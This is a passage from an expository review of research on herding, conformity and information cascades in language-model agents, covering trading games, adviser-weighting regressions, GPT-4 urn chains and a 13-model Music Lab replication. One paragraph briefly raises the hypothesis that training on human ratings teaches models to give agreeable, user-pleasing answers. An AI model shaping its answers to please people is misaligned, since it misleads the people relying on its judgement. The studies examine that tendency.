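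The 63% is again an average over models that differed widely. In Treatment II, both Claude models calculated the value from the signal alone in 99% of their passages, Nova Pro in 66% and Llama 3 in 4%. Llama 3 wrote more loosely about what was likely or what seemed a good deal. For example, one Llama 3 copy with a bad signal wanted to sell at 84.48 to "get rid of a potentially worthless asset", and added that the market maker might be overestimating the value.

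Claude 3.7 classified its own explanations along with the other models', which is not ideal, but Hansen and Lee found the same split with a cruder method. They used a topic model, a statistical technique that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Over 90% of Llama 3's passages fell into a group with words such as "likely", "believe" and "think", while the other models' passages fell almost entirely into two groups about expected values and prices.

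Llama 3 followed its signal in every decision in Treatments II and III, so the history made no difference to what it chose. Its explanations still referred to earlier trades or the market trend in 31% of passages in Treatment II and 67% in Treatment III.

It is unclear how far the models' explanations show why they chose as they did. In their first draft, Hansen and Lee treated the explanations as informative about the decision process. In the March 2026 draft, they warn that the explanations may not reflect the reasoning behind the decisions, though they note that explanations and decisions are consistent. This consistency is weak support, because a model can write a fitting justification for a choice it reached in some other way.

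The prompt asked for the two trades first and the explanations afterwards. Language models write their answers in order, so for the three models that answered directly, the written explanation can't have caused the trade. Claude 3.7 could have done the calculation during its extended thinking, before it answered, but the analysis covers only the short explanations.

An explanation could still have affected later rounds, because the copy that wrote it saw it again in its memory. The correct values in the first round are 70 and 30. A copy that wrote them down in that round had them in its prompt for the rest of the session, and may have kept using them partly for that reason. Running the game again with the earlier trades in memory but without the earlier explanations would be an easy way to test this.

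*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), a study of a simulated asset market whose traders are all AI agents, reports a notably tight link between the agents' stated expectations and their trades. But something else could have produced both, so the link doesn't show that the expectations caused the trades.

The models' choices are better evidence than their explanations. Copies of the models abstained on a bad signal at a price of exactly 30 and bought on a bad signal at 15.52. An agent that valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one would do the same, but an agent that simply preferred to follow its own signal would have no reason to. A breakdown of the choices at every price would show how general this pattern was, but Hansen and Lee give only overall percentages and a few examples.

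### The case for fewer bubbles

Hansen and Lee conclude that markets might have fewer asset-price bubbles if AI systems made or guided more trades, because fewer traders would abandon their own information to follow a crowd. Trades based on different private signals might also be less correlated. In most of their explanations, the models never mention what the earlier trades revealed, which suggests that they overlooked this information. The paper's description of them as "averse to herding" implies instead that they recognised the option of herding and avoided it.

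Hansen and Lee call these implications speculative. They didn't try to model a realistic market, and they caution that results from today's models may not hold for later ones. They also found that the models' behaviour changed considerably when the prompt pointed out profitable herding or when the signals had misleading colours.

Hansen and Lee's definition of herding leaves out other ways AI traders could move together. They acknowledge but set aside the risks that many firms might rely on the same few models and that trading programs might learn to collude. They also note that if many traders used AI to interpret the news, they might all receive much the same signal. Traders who followed such similar signals would buy and sell together without herding, but the experiment can't show this effect because the computer drew each trader's signal separately.

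Less herding is not always an improvement. Hansen and Lee point out that profitable herding can speed up the correction of a wrong price, though it can also make prices more volatile and sometimes push them the wrong way. The error that kept the models from herding could also keep prices from reaching the true value. In Treatment I, if every agent valued the asset at 70 or 30 and abstained at ties, the price would stay between 30 and 70 indefinitely, even though the asset is worth either 0 or 100. Prices do approach the true value in the simulated markets that Hansen and Lee built from their results, but those simulations apply the same mix of Treatment I decisions at every price, whereas the mix in the experiment depended heavily on the price.

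## The finding that models use others' choices as evidence and overweight them when signals are weak

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on a task without a price and found that they do use other players' choices. The models usually gave up a private signal when two advisers disagreed with it. When all the evidence was weak, they gave the advisers' opinions more weight than Bayes' rule warrants. The nine included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which made almost no use of earlier trades in Hansen and Lee's trading game.

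### Three cases and 52 trials

Each model played a professional who had to choose between two equally likely answers. The clinician diagnosed either appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis (an inflammation of the colon), the defence lawyer predicted acquittal or conviction, and the investment analyst classified a start-up as a venture capital or a conservative investment.

The private signal was a single fact about the case, such as a symptom. The model also saw the decisions of one to three advisers, each labelled as a human or an AI. In each case, every adviser was as accurate as the private signal, with q = 2/3 in the medical case, 0.55 in the legal case and 0.70 in the investment case. The best answer is therefore the one supported by more signals, where the private signal and each adviser's decision count equally. If there is a tie, both answers are equally good.

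The other eight models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, all from 2024 or 2025. The prompt instructed them to reason step by step, choose an answer and state their confidence from 50 to 100. Each model completed the 52 trials in each case three times.

In the medical case, the strongest evidence in any trial gave a posterior probability of 0.89, which corresponds to three agreeing signals (odds of 8:1). Three advisers and a private signal that all agreed would give 0.94 (16:1). The researchers might have treated a third agreeing adviser as uninformative. Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber did this in the human experiment that this one builds on, *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (2016), because a third player who has heard two matching guesses would repeat them whatever their own signal.

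A simpler explanation, based on the number of trials, is that the models probably never saw three advisers agree. There are two possible private signals, and each adviser can be human or AI and can favour either answer. Ignoring the order of the advisers, that makes 68 combinations, and in 16 of them three advisers all agree. Leaving those out gives exactly 52 trials and a highest posterior of 0.89.

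### Two advisers against one private signal

As the evidence for the more likely answer grew, the models chose it more often and with more confidence. The table shows averages over the nine models, with the Bayesian probability in brackets after the stated confidence.

| Lead of the likelier answer | Medical: chose it | Medical: confidence | Legal: chose it | Legal: confidence | Investment: chose it | Investment: confidence |
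|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 94% | 66% (67%) | 94% | 57% (55%) | 85% | 63% (70%) |
| Two signals | 99% | 77% (80%) | 100% | 61% (60%) | 100% | 78% (84%) |
| Three signals | 100% | 86% (89%) | 100% | 68% (65%) | 100% | 87% (93%) |

Most of these trials don't test whether a model will give up its private signal, because that signal is on the winning side. It is on the losing side only when two advisers agree against it, which happens in six of the 52 trials if the count above is right. The first row pools those six with eight trials in which two advisers disagree and the private signal decides.

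Zhong, Liu and colleagues don't report the two kinds of trial separately, but their averages show that in the six harder trials, the models followed the two advisers against their own signal at least 86% of the time in the medical case, 85% in the legal case and 66% in the investment case. These are the rates if the models made no mistakes in the eight easier trials. If they did make mistakes there, they followed the advisers more often in the other six.

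When the private signal agreed with the two advisers, the models always chose that answer. In the medical and legal cases, the models therefore usually followed two matching opinions whichever private signal they had, which meets the definition of an information cascade.

In another 16 trials the evidence was tied. The models chose the answer their private signal favoured in 54% of ties in the medical case, 61% in the investment case and 40% in the legal case. The legal figure is the first sign of a preference for the advisers, though a weak one, since the paper gives no significance test for it and the standard deviation is 34 percentage points.

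### Estimating the decision weights

A decision weight measures how strongly a piece of evidence moves a player, compared with how strongly it should. The Bayesian value is 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues estimate a weight for each source of evidence with this equation, written here for one case and with simpler labels:

log odds of the first answer = b₀ + b₁ × private + b₂ × human + b₃ × AI + model's bias + error

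"Private" is the log odds that the private signal contributes, positive if it favours the first answer and negative if it favours the second. "Human" is the sum of the same quantity over the human advisers, and "AI" is the sum over the AI advisers. The constant b₀ captures any general lean towards the first answer, and the model's bias captures one model's own lean. The regression finds the weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ that best fit the responses.

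In the legal case, one signal shifts the log-odds by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. Suppose a model's private signal favours acquittal, while two human experts predict conviction. Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of acquittal are 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, so the probability of conviction is 55%. The model's estimated weights are 0.81 for its private signal and 1.55 for each human expert, which gives 0.81 × 0.20 − 1.55 × 0.40 = −0.46 and a 61% probability of conviction. The model correctly favours conviction but is more confident than it should be.

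| Case | Signal accuracy | Private signal | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.55 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 1.56 |
| Medical | 2/3 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The paper interprets these weights as two modes of decision-making. The models are cautious and underweight all the evidence when signals are stronger, and they rely on others' choices when signals are weak.

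The overweighting could hardly have reduced the models' accuracy in this experiment. In every trial where one answer was likelier, the legal weights favour that answer, and where the answers were equally likely, they only break the tie in the advisers' favour. Overweighting would do harm when a model's private signal was more accurate than an adviser's. If the same weights applied, a model would follow a single adviser with 55% accuracy over its own contrary signal unless that signal was more than about 59% accurate.

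### What the weights measure

Near-certain choices could in principle produce very large weights, because one legal signal is such weak evidence. When the likelier legal answer led by one signal, the models chose it 94% of the time. The log odds of 94% are about 2.7, so an estimate based on choice rates would give weights above 13. A rate of 100% has no finite log odds.

The paper defines the left-hand side of the equation as the odds of choosing the first answer, but weights as low as 1.55 cannot have come from raw choice rates, and they fit the models' stated confidence much better. In the legal case, the estimated weights predict 69% confidence given a private signal and two agreeing human experts, and the reported average is 68%. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) explicitly used confidence when they ran the medical case with people in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on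 decision making in human-AI teams*.

Schöbel and colleagues had avoided the problem differently. They estimated weights from people's choices, but added a separate parameter for how consistently a person picks the likelier answer. Someone who always picks it then gets a high consistency score instead of inflated weights.

Using confidence also has a drawback when signals are weak, because small errors in stated confidence change the weight a lot. A model that states 58% where 55% is correct gets a weight of 1.6, while the same error of three percentage points at q = 0.70 gives a weight of less than 1.2. Habitually rounding 55% up to 60% would give a weight of 2. The legal result amounts to average confidence of 68% where 65% was correct. However, rounding does not easily explain why the advisers got nearly twice the weight of the private signal, since the models used the same scale for both.

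The medical weights have a more serious problem. If the private signal and two advisers each add 0.69, the reported weights imply a confidence of 79% when all three agree, but the models' average was 86%. The reported weights match the confidence figures at every lead only if the researchers entered each medical signal in the regression as 1 instead of 0.69. If so, the correct weights are about 0.82 for the private signal, 0.96 for human advisers and 0.95 for AI advisers.

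With that correction, the private signal has nearly the same weight in all three cases (0.81, 0.82 and 0.85), while the advisers' weight falls from 1.55 to 0.96 to 0.71 as the signals become more accurate. This supports the claim that models rely relatively more on others when evidence is weak, but undermines the claim that they heavily underweighted the advisers in the medical case.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues also describe the pattern as universal across the nine models, because the regression found no variation between them. But the regression allowed the models to differ only in their lean towards the first-listed answer. It used the same three weights for all of them, so it could not have detected a model that ignored its advisers. The models' choices clearly differed, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o4-mini nearly perfect even at small leads and Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small much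 less reliable there.

### Whether extra weight is social pressure

Psychologists distinguish informational influence, in which people follow others because they treat others' choices as evidence, from normative influence, in which people follow others to gain approval or avoid rejection. Informational influence predicts the observed rise in confidence as more signals agree. Zhong, Liu and colleagues interpret the extra weight in the legal case as a sign of an additional "normative-like" influence.

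That step is hard to justify, since a player who overestimates the advisers' accuracy would also show a weight above 1. In the legal case, the models responded to each adviser as if that adviser were right 58% of the time instead of 55%. They responded as if the figure were 66% in the medical case, after the correction above, and 65% in the investment case, where the true accuracy was 70%. A model would produce this pattern if it partly replaced the stated accuracy with a general notion of how reliable professionals are. It would then overrate weak advisers and underrate strong ones, even without any tendency to conform.

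The design also uses only one story for each level of accuracy. All the trials at q = 0.55 were about lawyers, so the wording of the legal case may account for some of the difference. The story mattered when Schöbel and colleagues gave people the same problem as an urn game and as a medical diagnosis, both at q = 2/3. In ties, people followed their private signal 80% of the time with the urns and 57% with the diagnosis (counting only diagnoses by colleagues of equal rank). Running every level of accuracy with every story would separate the two effects.

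A test of normative influence has to change the social situation while holding the evidence constant. Schöbel and colleagues did this by attributing some diagnoses to a medical director and others to an assistant physician, and telling participants that both were equally accurate. People gave the director's diagnosis more weight, though they may also have doubted that the two were equally accurate. Conformity researchers have long used another method, comparing answers that others will see with answers given anonymously. Researchers could easily adapt this method to models by telling a model that its advisers will, or won't, learn its answer.

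Zhong, Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why a language model might act as if it wanted approval: it may reproduce patterns of group behaviour from human text, or training on human ratings may have taught it that agreeable answers earn higher scores. *Who Has The Final Say?* (2025), which examined how agreement and disagreement from one conversation partner shift ChatGPT's selections, similarly describes the model's behaviour as consistent with pleasing the user, but denies that it feels social pressure. Either explanation could be true of models in general, but the legal weights don't favour either one over the simpler explanation that the models misjudged accuracy.

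### Human and AI advisers

Labelling an adviser "human" or "AI" made no detectable difference. This label was the only social feature that varied within each case, and the weights for the two kinds of adviser were within 0.01 of each other in all three cases. Zhong, Liu and colleagues had expected models to favour human advisers, as people slightly did in the study by Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues.

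Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that labels strongly affected models' answers in a different task. They gave four models yes-or-no questions about reading passages, general reasoning and moral judgements. The prompt included a unanimous answer from one, three, five or nine respondents, described as domain experts, friends or other language models. This answer was right half the time, but the models weren't told this.

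With nine respondents, the models gave the reported wrong answer on 37% of reading questions when it came from experts and on 16% when it came from other language models. On moral questions, the rates were 64% and 39%. These rates include errors the models would have made anyway, since they got about 11% of the reading questions wrong without any advice. Friends had about the same influence as other language models.

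In a second experiment, the models saw opposite answers from one person and one language model. They seldom changed the answer they had given without advice. When they did, they moved towards the person's answer 81% to 95% of the time if the person was an expert, depending on the type of question, but only 28% to 40% of the time if the person was a friend.

The two studies are compatible. In the medical, legal and investment cases, the prompt gave every adviser the same accuracy, so the label gave no further information about who was likely to be right. Bajaj and Tiganj gave no accuracy figures, so a model could reasonably treat a domain expert as better informed than a friend. The models responded to claimed expertise but gave friends no extra weight for being human. Bajaj and Tiganj likewise suggest that the models have learned to treat an expert label as strong evidence.

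### A chain of GPT-4 players

Zhong, Liu and colleagues wrote the advisers' decisions themselves and never passed one model's answer to another. Their experiment can therefore show whether a model would join a cascade, but no cascade could grow from one player to the next. Each adviser's stated accuracy was that of an expert judging alone. Two such opinions are like two visible balls in the urn game, so the model never had to work out which earlier players had copied others.

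The tie rate allows a rough estimate of how a chain would behave. Suppose tied players followed the latest guess 60% of the time, the rate at which the models sided with the advisers in legal ties, and every player followed a lead of two. At q = 0.55, the chain would end in a wrong cascade about 44% of the time, compared with 40% if tied players kept to their own signals. Players who decided alone would be wrong 45% of the time.

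Leng and Yuan (2023), in *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?*, had already run a short chain of this kind in which the players produced the history themselves. Four copies of GPT-4 guessed in turn which of two urns a ball had come from, with q = 2/3. From the second turn on, a player could pay to see an earlier player's guess, along with any guesses that player had seen. A correct guess earned 100 points. Leng and Yuan ran the game 100 times each at prices of 0, 4 and 8 points.

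When looking was free, every player saw the whole history. GPT-4 always kept to its own draw against a single opposing guess. The third player kept to its own draw in 43% of cases when both earlier guesses disagreed with it, and the fourth did so in 12% of cases when all three earlier guesses disagreed. A Bayesian would have followed the earlier guesses in both situations. The fourth player also kept to its own draw in 93% of ties. Later players guessed more accurately than earlier ones, as expected if they were learning from the history.

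The fall from 43% to 12% is larger than the evidence warrants. After two guesses of red, a third player with a red ball guesses red, and one with a blue ball guesses red 57% of the time. A third guess of red therefore multiplies the odds of the red-majority urn by only about 1.2. For a player with a blue ball, the probability of that urn is 67% after two red guesses and 71% after three. GPT-4 seems to have responded more to the number of matching guesses than to how much evidence they provided.

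These rates are imprecise. In 100 runs, the third player's signal would conflict with two matching guesses only about 22 times, and the fourth player's signal would conflict with three matching guesses about 18 times. Leng and Yuan also set the temperature to zero, so the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Third players in this situation see little more than two versions of the prompt, one for each colour, so the 22 runs are far from 22 independent decisions.

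The second player still paid to see the first player's guess in 18% of runs when it cost 4 points, and in 8% when it cost 8 points. Those points were wasted, because one earlier guess can at most tie with the player's own signal.

Leng and Yuan concluded that GPT-4 learns from others. They had GPT-4 summarise the reasons it gave, which included Bayesian reasoning and following the majority. Zhong, Liu and colleagues object that such explanations may only echo the scientific texts in a model's training data, so they estimated weights instead. The abstract and introduction of Leng and Yuan's October 2024 revision no longer mention the urn experiment and focus on fairness, self-interest and reciprocity.

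GPT-4's reluctance to give up its own draw also appears in *Steering the Herd* (2025), which examines how a planner could influence a sequence of learners. The models it tested reacted too little to private signals that fitted what they already believed and too much to signals that contradicted it. A player who reacts this way needs a stronger public history before entering a cascade. For example, after two revealing guesses of red at q = 2/3, a blue ball should lower the odds on the red-majority urn from 4:1 to 2:1. A player who gives that ball more than twice its proper weight in log odds will favour blue instead, so the cascade does not start.

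## The finding that populations of models herd more than people

The chains in Leng and Yuan's experiment were only four players long, while Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran chains of 720 in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They rebuilt the Music Lab, an experiment on musical taste, with 13 language models in place of human listeners. They concluded that populations of models are generally more prone to herding than people and recover from it less reliably. Their evidence is strong for models that answer directly and mixed for models that reason first.

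### The Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) asked why hit songs, books and films are so much more successful than the rest and yet so hard to predict. A real market runs only once, so nobody can check whether a hit would succeed a second time. They therefore built a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website for teenagers.

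The site assigned visitors at random. Some entered an independent world, where they saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight influence worlds, where they also saw how many people in that world had already downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, and visitors could not see the counts from other worlds. About 700 people entered each influence world and about 1,400 entered the independent world. A song's popularity in the independent world served as the measure of its appeal.

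Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order. In the second run, visitors to the influence worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. This made popularity harder to overlook, but it also put popular songs where people look first. Later experiments tried to separate the two effects. According to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), one of them found that a song's position mattered twice as much as social influence.

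In both runs, success was more unequal in all eight influence worlds than in the independent one, and the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were larger in the second run. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Salganik and colleagues describe this as similar but not identical to an information cascade. Unlike a player in the urn game, a visitor to the Music Lab had 48 options, no correct answer and only their own taste to judge by.

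### Thirteen models and 48 new songs

Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs with Suno, a music-generating program, so that the songs could not be in any model's training data. The models received only titles and lyrics. Each "agent" was a separate run of a model with a short persona consisting of an age, gender, country and two favourite music genres.

Each agent first saw all 48 song titles, each with the number of recommendations from earlier agents, and picked exactly four. It then received the lyrics of those four songs, again with the counts, and chose whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn. Agents never exchanged messages, so they learned about one another only from the counts and sometimes the order of the list.

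Each model supplied the agents for 17 worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In each of eight weak-influence worlds, 720 agents saw the counts beside titles in a fresh random order. In eight strong-influence worlds of the same size, the titles were listed from most to least recommended. The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

### Divergence and unpredictability

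A song's market share is its fraction of all the recommendations in its world. Hashemi and colleagues' first measure, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the shares in an influence world with those in the same model's independent world:

divergence = sum over all songs of share × ln(share / independent share)

Suppose there are only two songs, and agents who choose independently give A 60% of their recommendations and B 40%. If A ends up with 90% in an influence world, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If B ends up with 90% instead, the divergence is 0.55, because that outcome is further from what the agents prefer on their own. Identical shares give zero. (Hashemi and colleagues add half a recommendation to every song's count, since a song that nobody chose independently could otherwise make the divergence infinite.)

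Unpredictability compares the influence worlds with each other. For each song, it is the average difference in market share over all pairs of worlds, and these values are then averaged over all songs. If A takes 90% in one world and 10% in another, both songs' shares differ by 0.8, so unpredictability is 0.8. If A takes 90% in both worlds, unpredictability is zero, although each world still has a divergence of 0.23. Divergence therefore also rises when the counts shift market shares the same way in every world, which does not raise unpredictability.

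With 48 songs, most shares are small, and so are the published unpredictability values. These values are easier to interpret when multiplied by 24, half the number of songs, which gives the fraction of recommendations that would have to move to other songs to make two worlds match.

### How far the populations strayed

All 13 models diverged significantly from their independent judgements under both kinds of influence. Their average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues calculated the human figures by applying the same formula to the original Music Lab downloads.

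The ratio fell from nine to four even though the models' average divergence rose by about 65% from weak to strong influence, so the human figure must have nearly quadrupled. The order of the list probably explains much of the rise among people. Even when the order was random and there were no counts, people favoured the top of the list far more than most models did. Putting popular songs at the top would therefore have helped those songs more among people, whether or not anyone paid attention to the counts. Hashemi and colleagues argue that the comparison under strong influence is more likely to understate than overstate the difference between models and people. They suggest testing this by putting the least popular songs first.

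Some of the ninefold difference under weak influence may come from the models' narrower tastes. Their independent choices were much more concentrated than people's. On the Gini coefficient, where 0 means that all songs are equally popular and values near 1 mean that a few songs take almost everything, the models averaged 0.45 in the independent world and people 0.19. This concentration leaves more songs with tiny independent shares, and the divergence formula gives heavy weight to such a song if it becomes a hit. A song that takes 20% of an influence world adds 0.60 to the divergence if its independent share was 1%, and 1.06 if that share was 0.1%.

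Unpredictability is less sensitive to tiny shares, and the gap between models and people is smaller on that measure. Under strong influence, the eight models that answered directly averaged 0.0292, which means 70% of recommendations would have to move to make two typical worlds match, compared with 7% in the independent condition. The five reasoning models averaged about 37% under strong influence. The direct-answering models were more than twice as unpredictable as people, which puts people below 35%.

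Under weak influence, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than people. The counts increased inequality between songs less among the reasoning models than among people, and more among the direct-answering models.

The main pattern held in two checks. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for the direct-answering models slightly increased their average divergence and unpredictability. Letting agents read the lyrics of twelve songs instead of four reduced divergence under strong influence in all 13 models, from an average of 1.19 to 0.75. Part of the effect therefore comes from limiting how many songs an agent can open in the first stage, since it can't recommend a song it never opened.

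### The first 30 agents

Hashemi and colleagues also checked whether later recommendations followed the songs' independent appeal or the choices of whoever came first. The table gives the correlation with each under strong influence. The capability score is from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from a range of benchmarks.

| Population | Reasons before answering | Capability score | Market shares: influence worlds and independent world | Market shares: first 30 agents and all later agents |
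|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | yes | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | 21 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 19 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 nano | yes | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | no | 14 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | no | 11 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | no | 7 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
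| Gemma 3 27B | no | 7 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | no | 6 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | no | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| People | – | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |

In every population in the table, the first 30 choosers predicted later popularity better than independent appeal did. The difference was most extreme for Gemma 3 4B, whose first 30 agents determined the market shares almost exactly. Those shares had little to do with what the model recommended when it saw no counts. For GPT-5, the two correlations are close, so early choices may have predicted later ones largely because the agents all liked the same songs.

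In six of the 13 models, popularity was more closely correlated with independent appeal than it was among people. This is partly because a model with a few strong favourites can maintain a high correlation more easily than a population with more even tastes. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that models herd more than people.

Under weak influence, people differed more clearly from the models. The first 30 people's downloads correlated weakly with later downloads (0.32), while independent appeal correlated strongly (0.74). In 12 of the 13 models, early agents' choices still predicted later choices better than independent appeal did. However, participants in those worlds downloaded only 1.2 songs on average, and more than half downloaded none, so 30 people made only about 36 downloads across 48 songs. Thirty agents could make up to 120 recommendations. The human correlation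 would therefore have been lower even if people had followed early choices as closely as the agents did.

Early choices also gave some information about which songs would win in human markets. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) used the Music Lab data to develop methods for forecasting the winning songs very early in a market.

### Whether the crowd corrects itself

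A cascade in the urn game stops new information from reaching later players, but a good song with few downloads in the Music Lab could still gain listeners one at a time. To see whether this happened, Hashemi and colleagues used a test that the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt had applied to the human data. They split each influence world's choices into an earlier and a later half and calculated how closely the song ranking in each half matched the independent ranking. A closer match in the later half counts as self-correction.

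Among people, the match improved in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

A change near zero can mean different things for different models. Gemini 3 Flash had little to correct because it never moved far from its independent preferences, while Gemma 3 4B had a lot to correct. Hashemi and colleagues say only that the models didn't reliably correct themselves over the 720 turns they observed, which doesn't rule out recovery in a longer run.

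### Capability and reasoning

More capable models diverged less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between capability score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. The correlation between capability score and unpredictability, measured relative to each model's own independent baseline, was −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence.

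That relative measure can be misleading because it can rise when the baseline falls. When agents could open twelve songs instead of four, unpredictability under strong influence fell, but the independent baseline fell by a larger proportion. The average ratio between them therefore rose from 8.6 to 13.0, which could be misread as stronger influence.

The effects of capability and reasoning are also hard to separate. The reasoning models averaged a score of 32 and the others 11, and the models also differ in size and training. Two pairs in the table give conflicting hints. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 come from the same developer and have similar scores, but popularity stayed much closer to independent appeal in R1, which reasons before answering. GPT-5 nano also reasons, yet it did much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, which doesn't. Running the same model with and without reasoning would be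 a better test.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the songs' popularity in every log from the influence worlds. This is unsurprising because the prompt displayed the counts, and it doesn't show how much the counts affected the model's decisions.

The link with capability was reversed in an experiment where agents had only the majority opinion to guide them. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes how De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave each of 50 agents one of two meaningless opinions, labelled with random letters. One at a time, agents saw everyone's current opinion and chose again, about ten times each on average. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always reached unanimity, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. More capable models could reach agreement in larger groups, and the strongest did so in groups of over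 a thousand.

The two results are compatible. An agent choosing between random letters has no reason to prefer either, so it loses nothing by joining the majority, and a more capable model may be better at working out the majority from a long list. With songs, an agent can judge the lyrics, and more capable models seem to rely on them more. Greater capability may therefore increase agreement when the options are arbitrary and reduce it when agents can judge the options themselves.

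### What the feedback adds

Zhong, Liu and colleagues gave their models fixed advice, but in these worlds the players' own choices produced the history. Hashemi and colleagues could therefore see how often leads arose and whether they grew.

A simple example shows why this matters. Suppose two songs have equal appeal and every agent recommends one of them. When song A leads by 60% to 40%, agents in one population recommend it 55% of the time, agents in another 60% and agents in a third 65%, with proportionate responses to other leads. In tests with single prompts, the three populations would look much alike. Over a long run, they behave very differently:

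- At 55%, each new recommendation tends to reduce the lead, and the songs drift back to an even split.
- At 60%, nothing pulls the shares either way, so they settle roughly where the first few choices happened to leave them.
- At 65%, the lead feeds on itself until nearly every recommendation goes to one song.

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) also prove, in *Bias Cascade*, that two populations can choose each option at the same rate as each other at every step and still produce opposite group outcomes, because their members respond differently to each other. In their example, two players are trying to coordinate, and the second learns what the first has just done. This information helps them coordinate if the second player copies the first, but prevents them from ever coordinating if the second player does the opposite. In both cases, each player chooses each option half the time.

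A single run in which the history came from the agents' own choices wouldn't be enough either. If one song took half the recommendations, an observer couldn't tell whether the agents really liked it or it had a lucky start. Hashemi and colleagues can distinguish these explanations because they used eight parallel worlds and an independent baseline.

### No benchmark for the right amount of following

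The agents in these worlds had no private signal to ignore, so they couldn't herd in the strict sense. Their personas gave them tastes, but tastes have no known accuracy and no song was the correct answer, so there is no Bayesian benchmark for their choices. Hashemi and colleagues can therefore show how much the counts influenced a population, but not whether that influence was excessive. Hansen and Lee, by contrast, could calculate how much following its signal cost a model in their trading game.

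Some of the copying may have been sensible. Agents picked their four songs before reading the lyrics, whereas the counts came from agents who had read them. A high count was therefore evidence, perhaps better than the title, that the lyrics were worth reading. But the counts didn't show how many agents had opened each song, so 40 recommendations from 50 readers looked the same as 40 from 400. An agent that took the counts at face value would overrate songs that many earlier agents had opened, which would help an early lead grow.

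The comparison with people is also loose, and Hashemi and colleagues call the human data a qualitative benchmark. People heard the songs, but the models only read the lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues answer that few models accept audio, that audio would have been costly for so many agents, and that a model given audio may not judge a song by its sound. They cite a test in which three of five audio models did about as well on music questions when noise or an unrelated track replaced the music.

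People downloaded songs, while the models recommended them. Hashemi and colleagues reply that downloading has no direct equivalent for an agent, and that either action adds one to a count that later choosers see. They set the number of songs per agent at four to match the average number that people played. But the median visitor listened to only one song, so a typical agent judged more songs than a typical person did. Hashemi and colleagues accept that only a new human experiment with the same lyrics and task could show whether the difference in herding comes from the choosers or the design.

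The agents in each population also all used the same model. Their personas gave them different stated tastes, but they shared whatever tendency the model had to respond to counts. If one agent overreacted to a lead of three, the rest probably would too. A population with a mixture of models might include agents that ignored the counts and kept recommending neglected songs, much like the revealers in the cascade model by Peres and colleagues. Hashemi and colleagues leave mixed populations, and groups of agents that discuss their choices, to future work.

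### Other histories that models made themselves

*Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* (2025) had agents rate a film one after another. In its example for GPT-4o mini, when agents had both personas and access to earlier ratings, a small early lead for one side grew until the minority opinion disappeared. With access to earlier ratings alone, new ratings stayed close to the early ones. With personas alone, positive and negative opinions kept fluctuating, and with neither, the model defaulted to positive ratings. These are case studies of single films, so they don't show how common each pattern is.

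Zheng and colleagues found much less influence than Hashemi and colleagues did. They turned 30 classic social-science experiments into small simulations and ran each five times with each of eight models. In one simulation, twelve readers voted in turn on a comment about longer library hours, with the running score in view. In the original human experiment, a single artificial upvote at the start attracted further upvotes. With the models, the artificial upvote changed later voting in the expected direction in 5 of 40 runs, changed it in the opposite direction in 5, and made no difference in 30. In one run, all twelve readers upvoted the comment whether it started at −1, 0 or +1. A simulation based on the Music Lab also showed no consistent effect.

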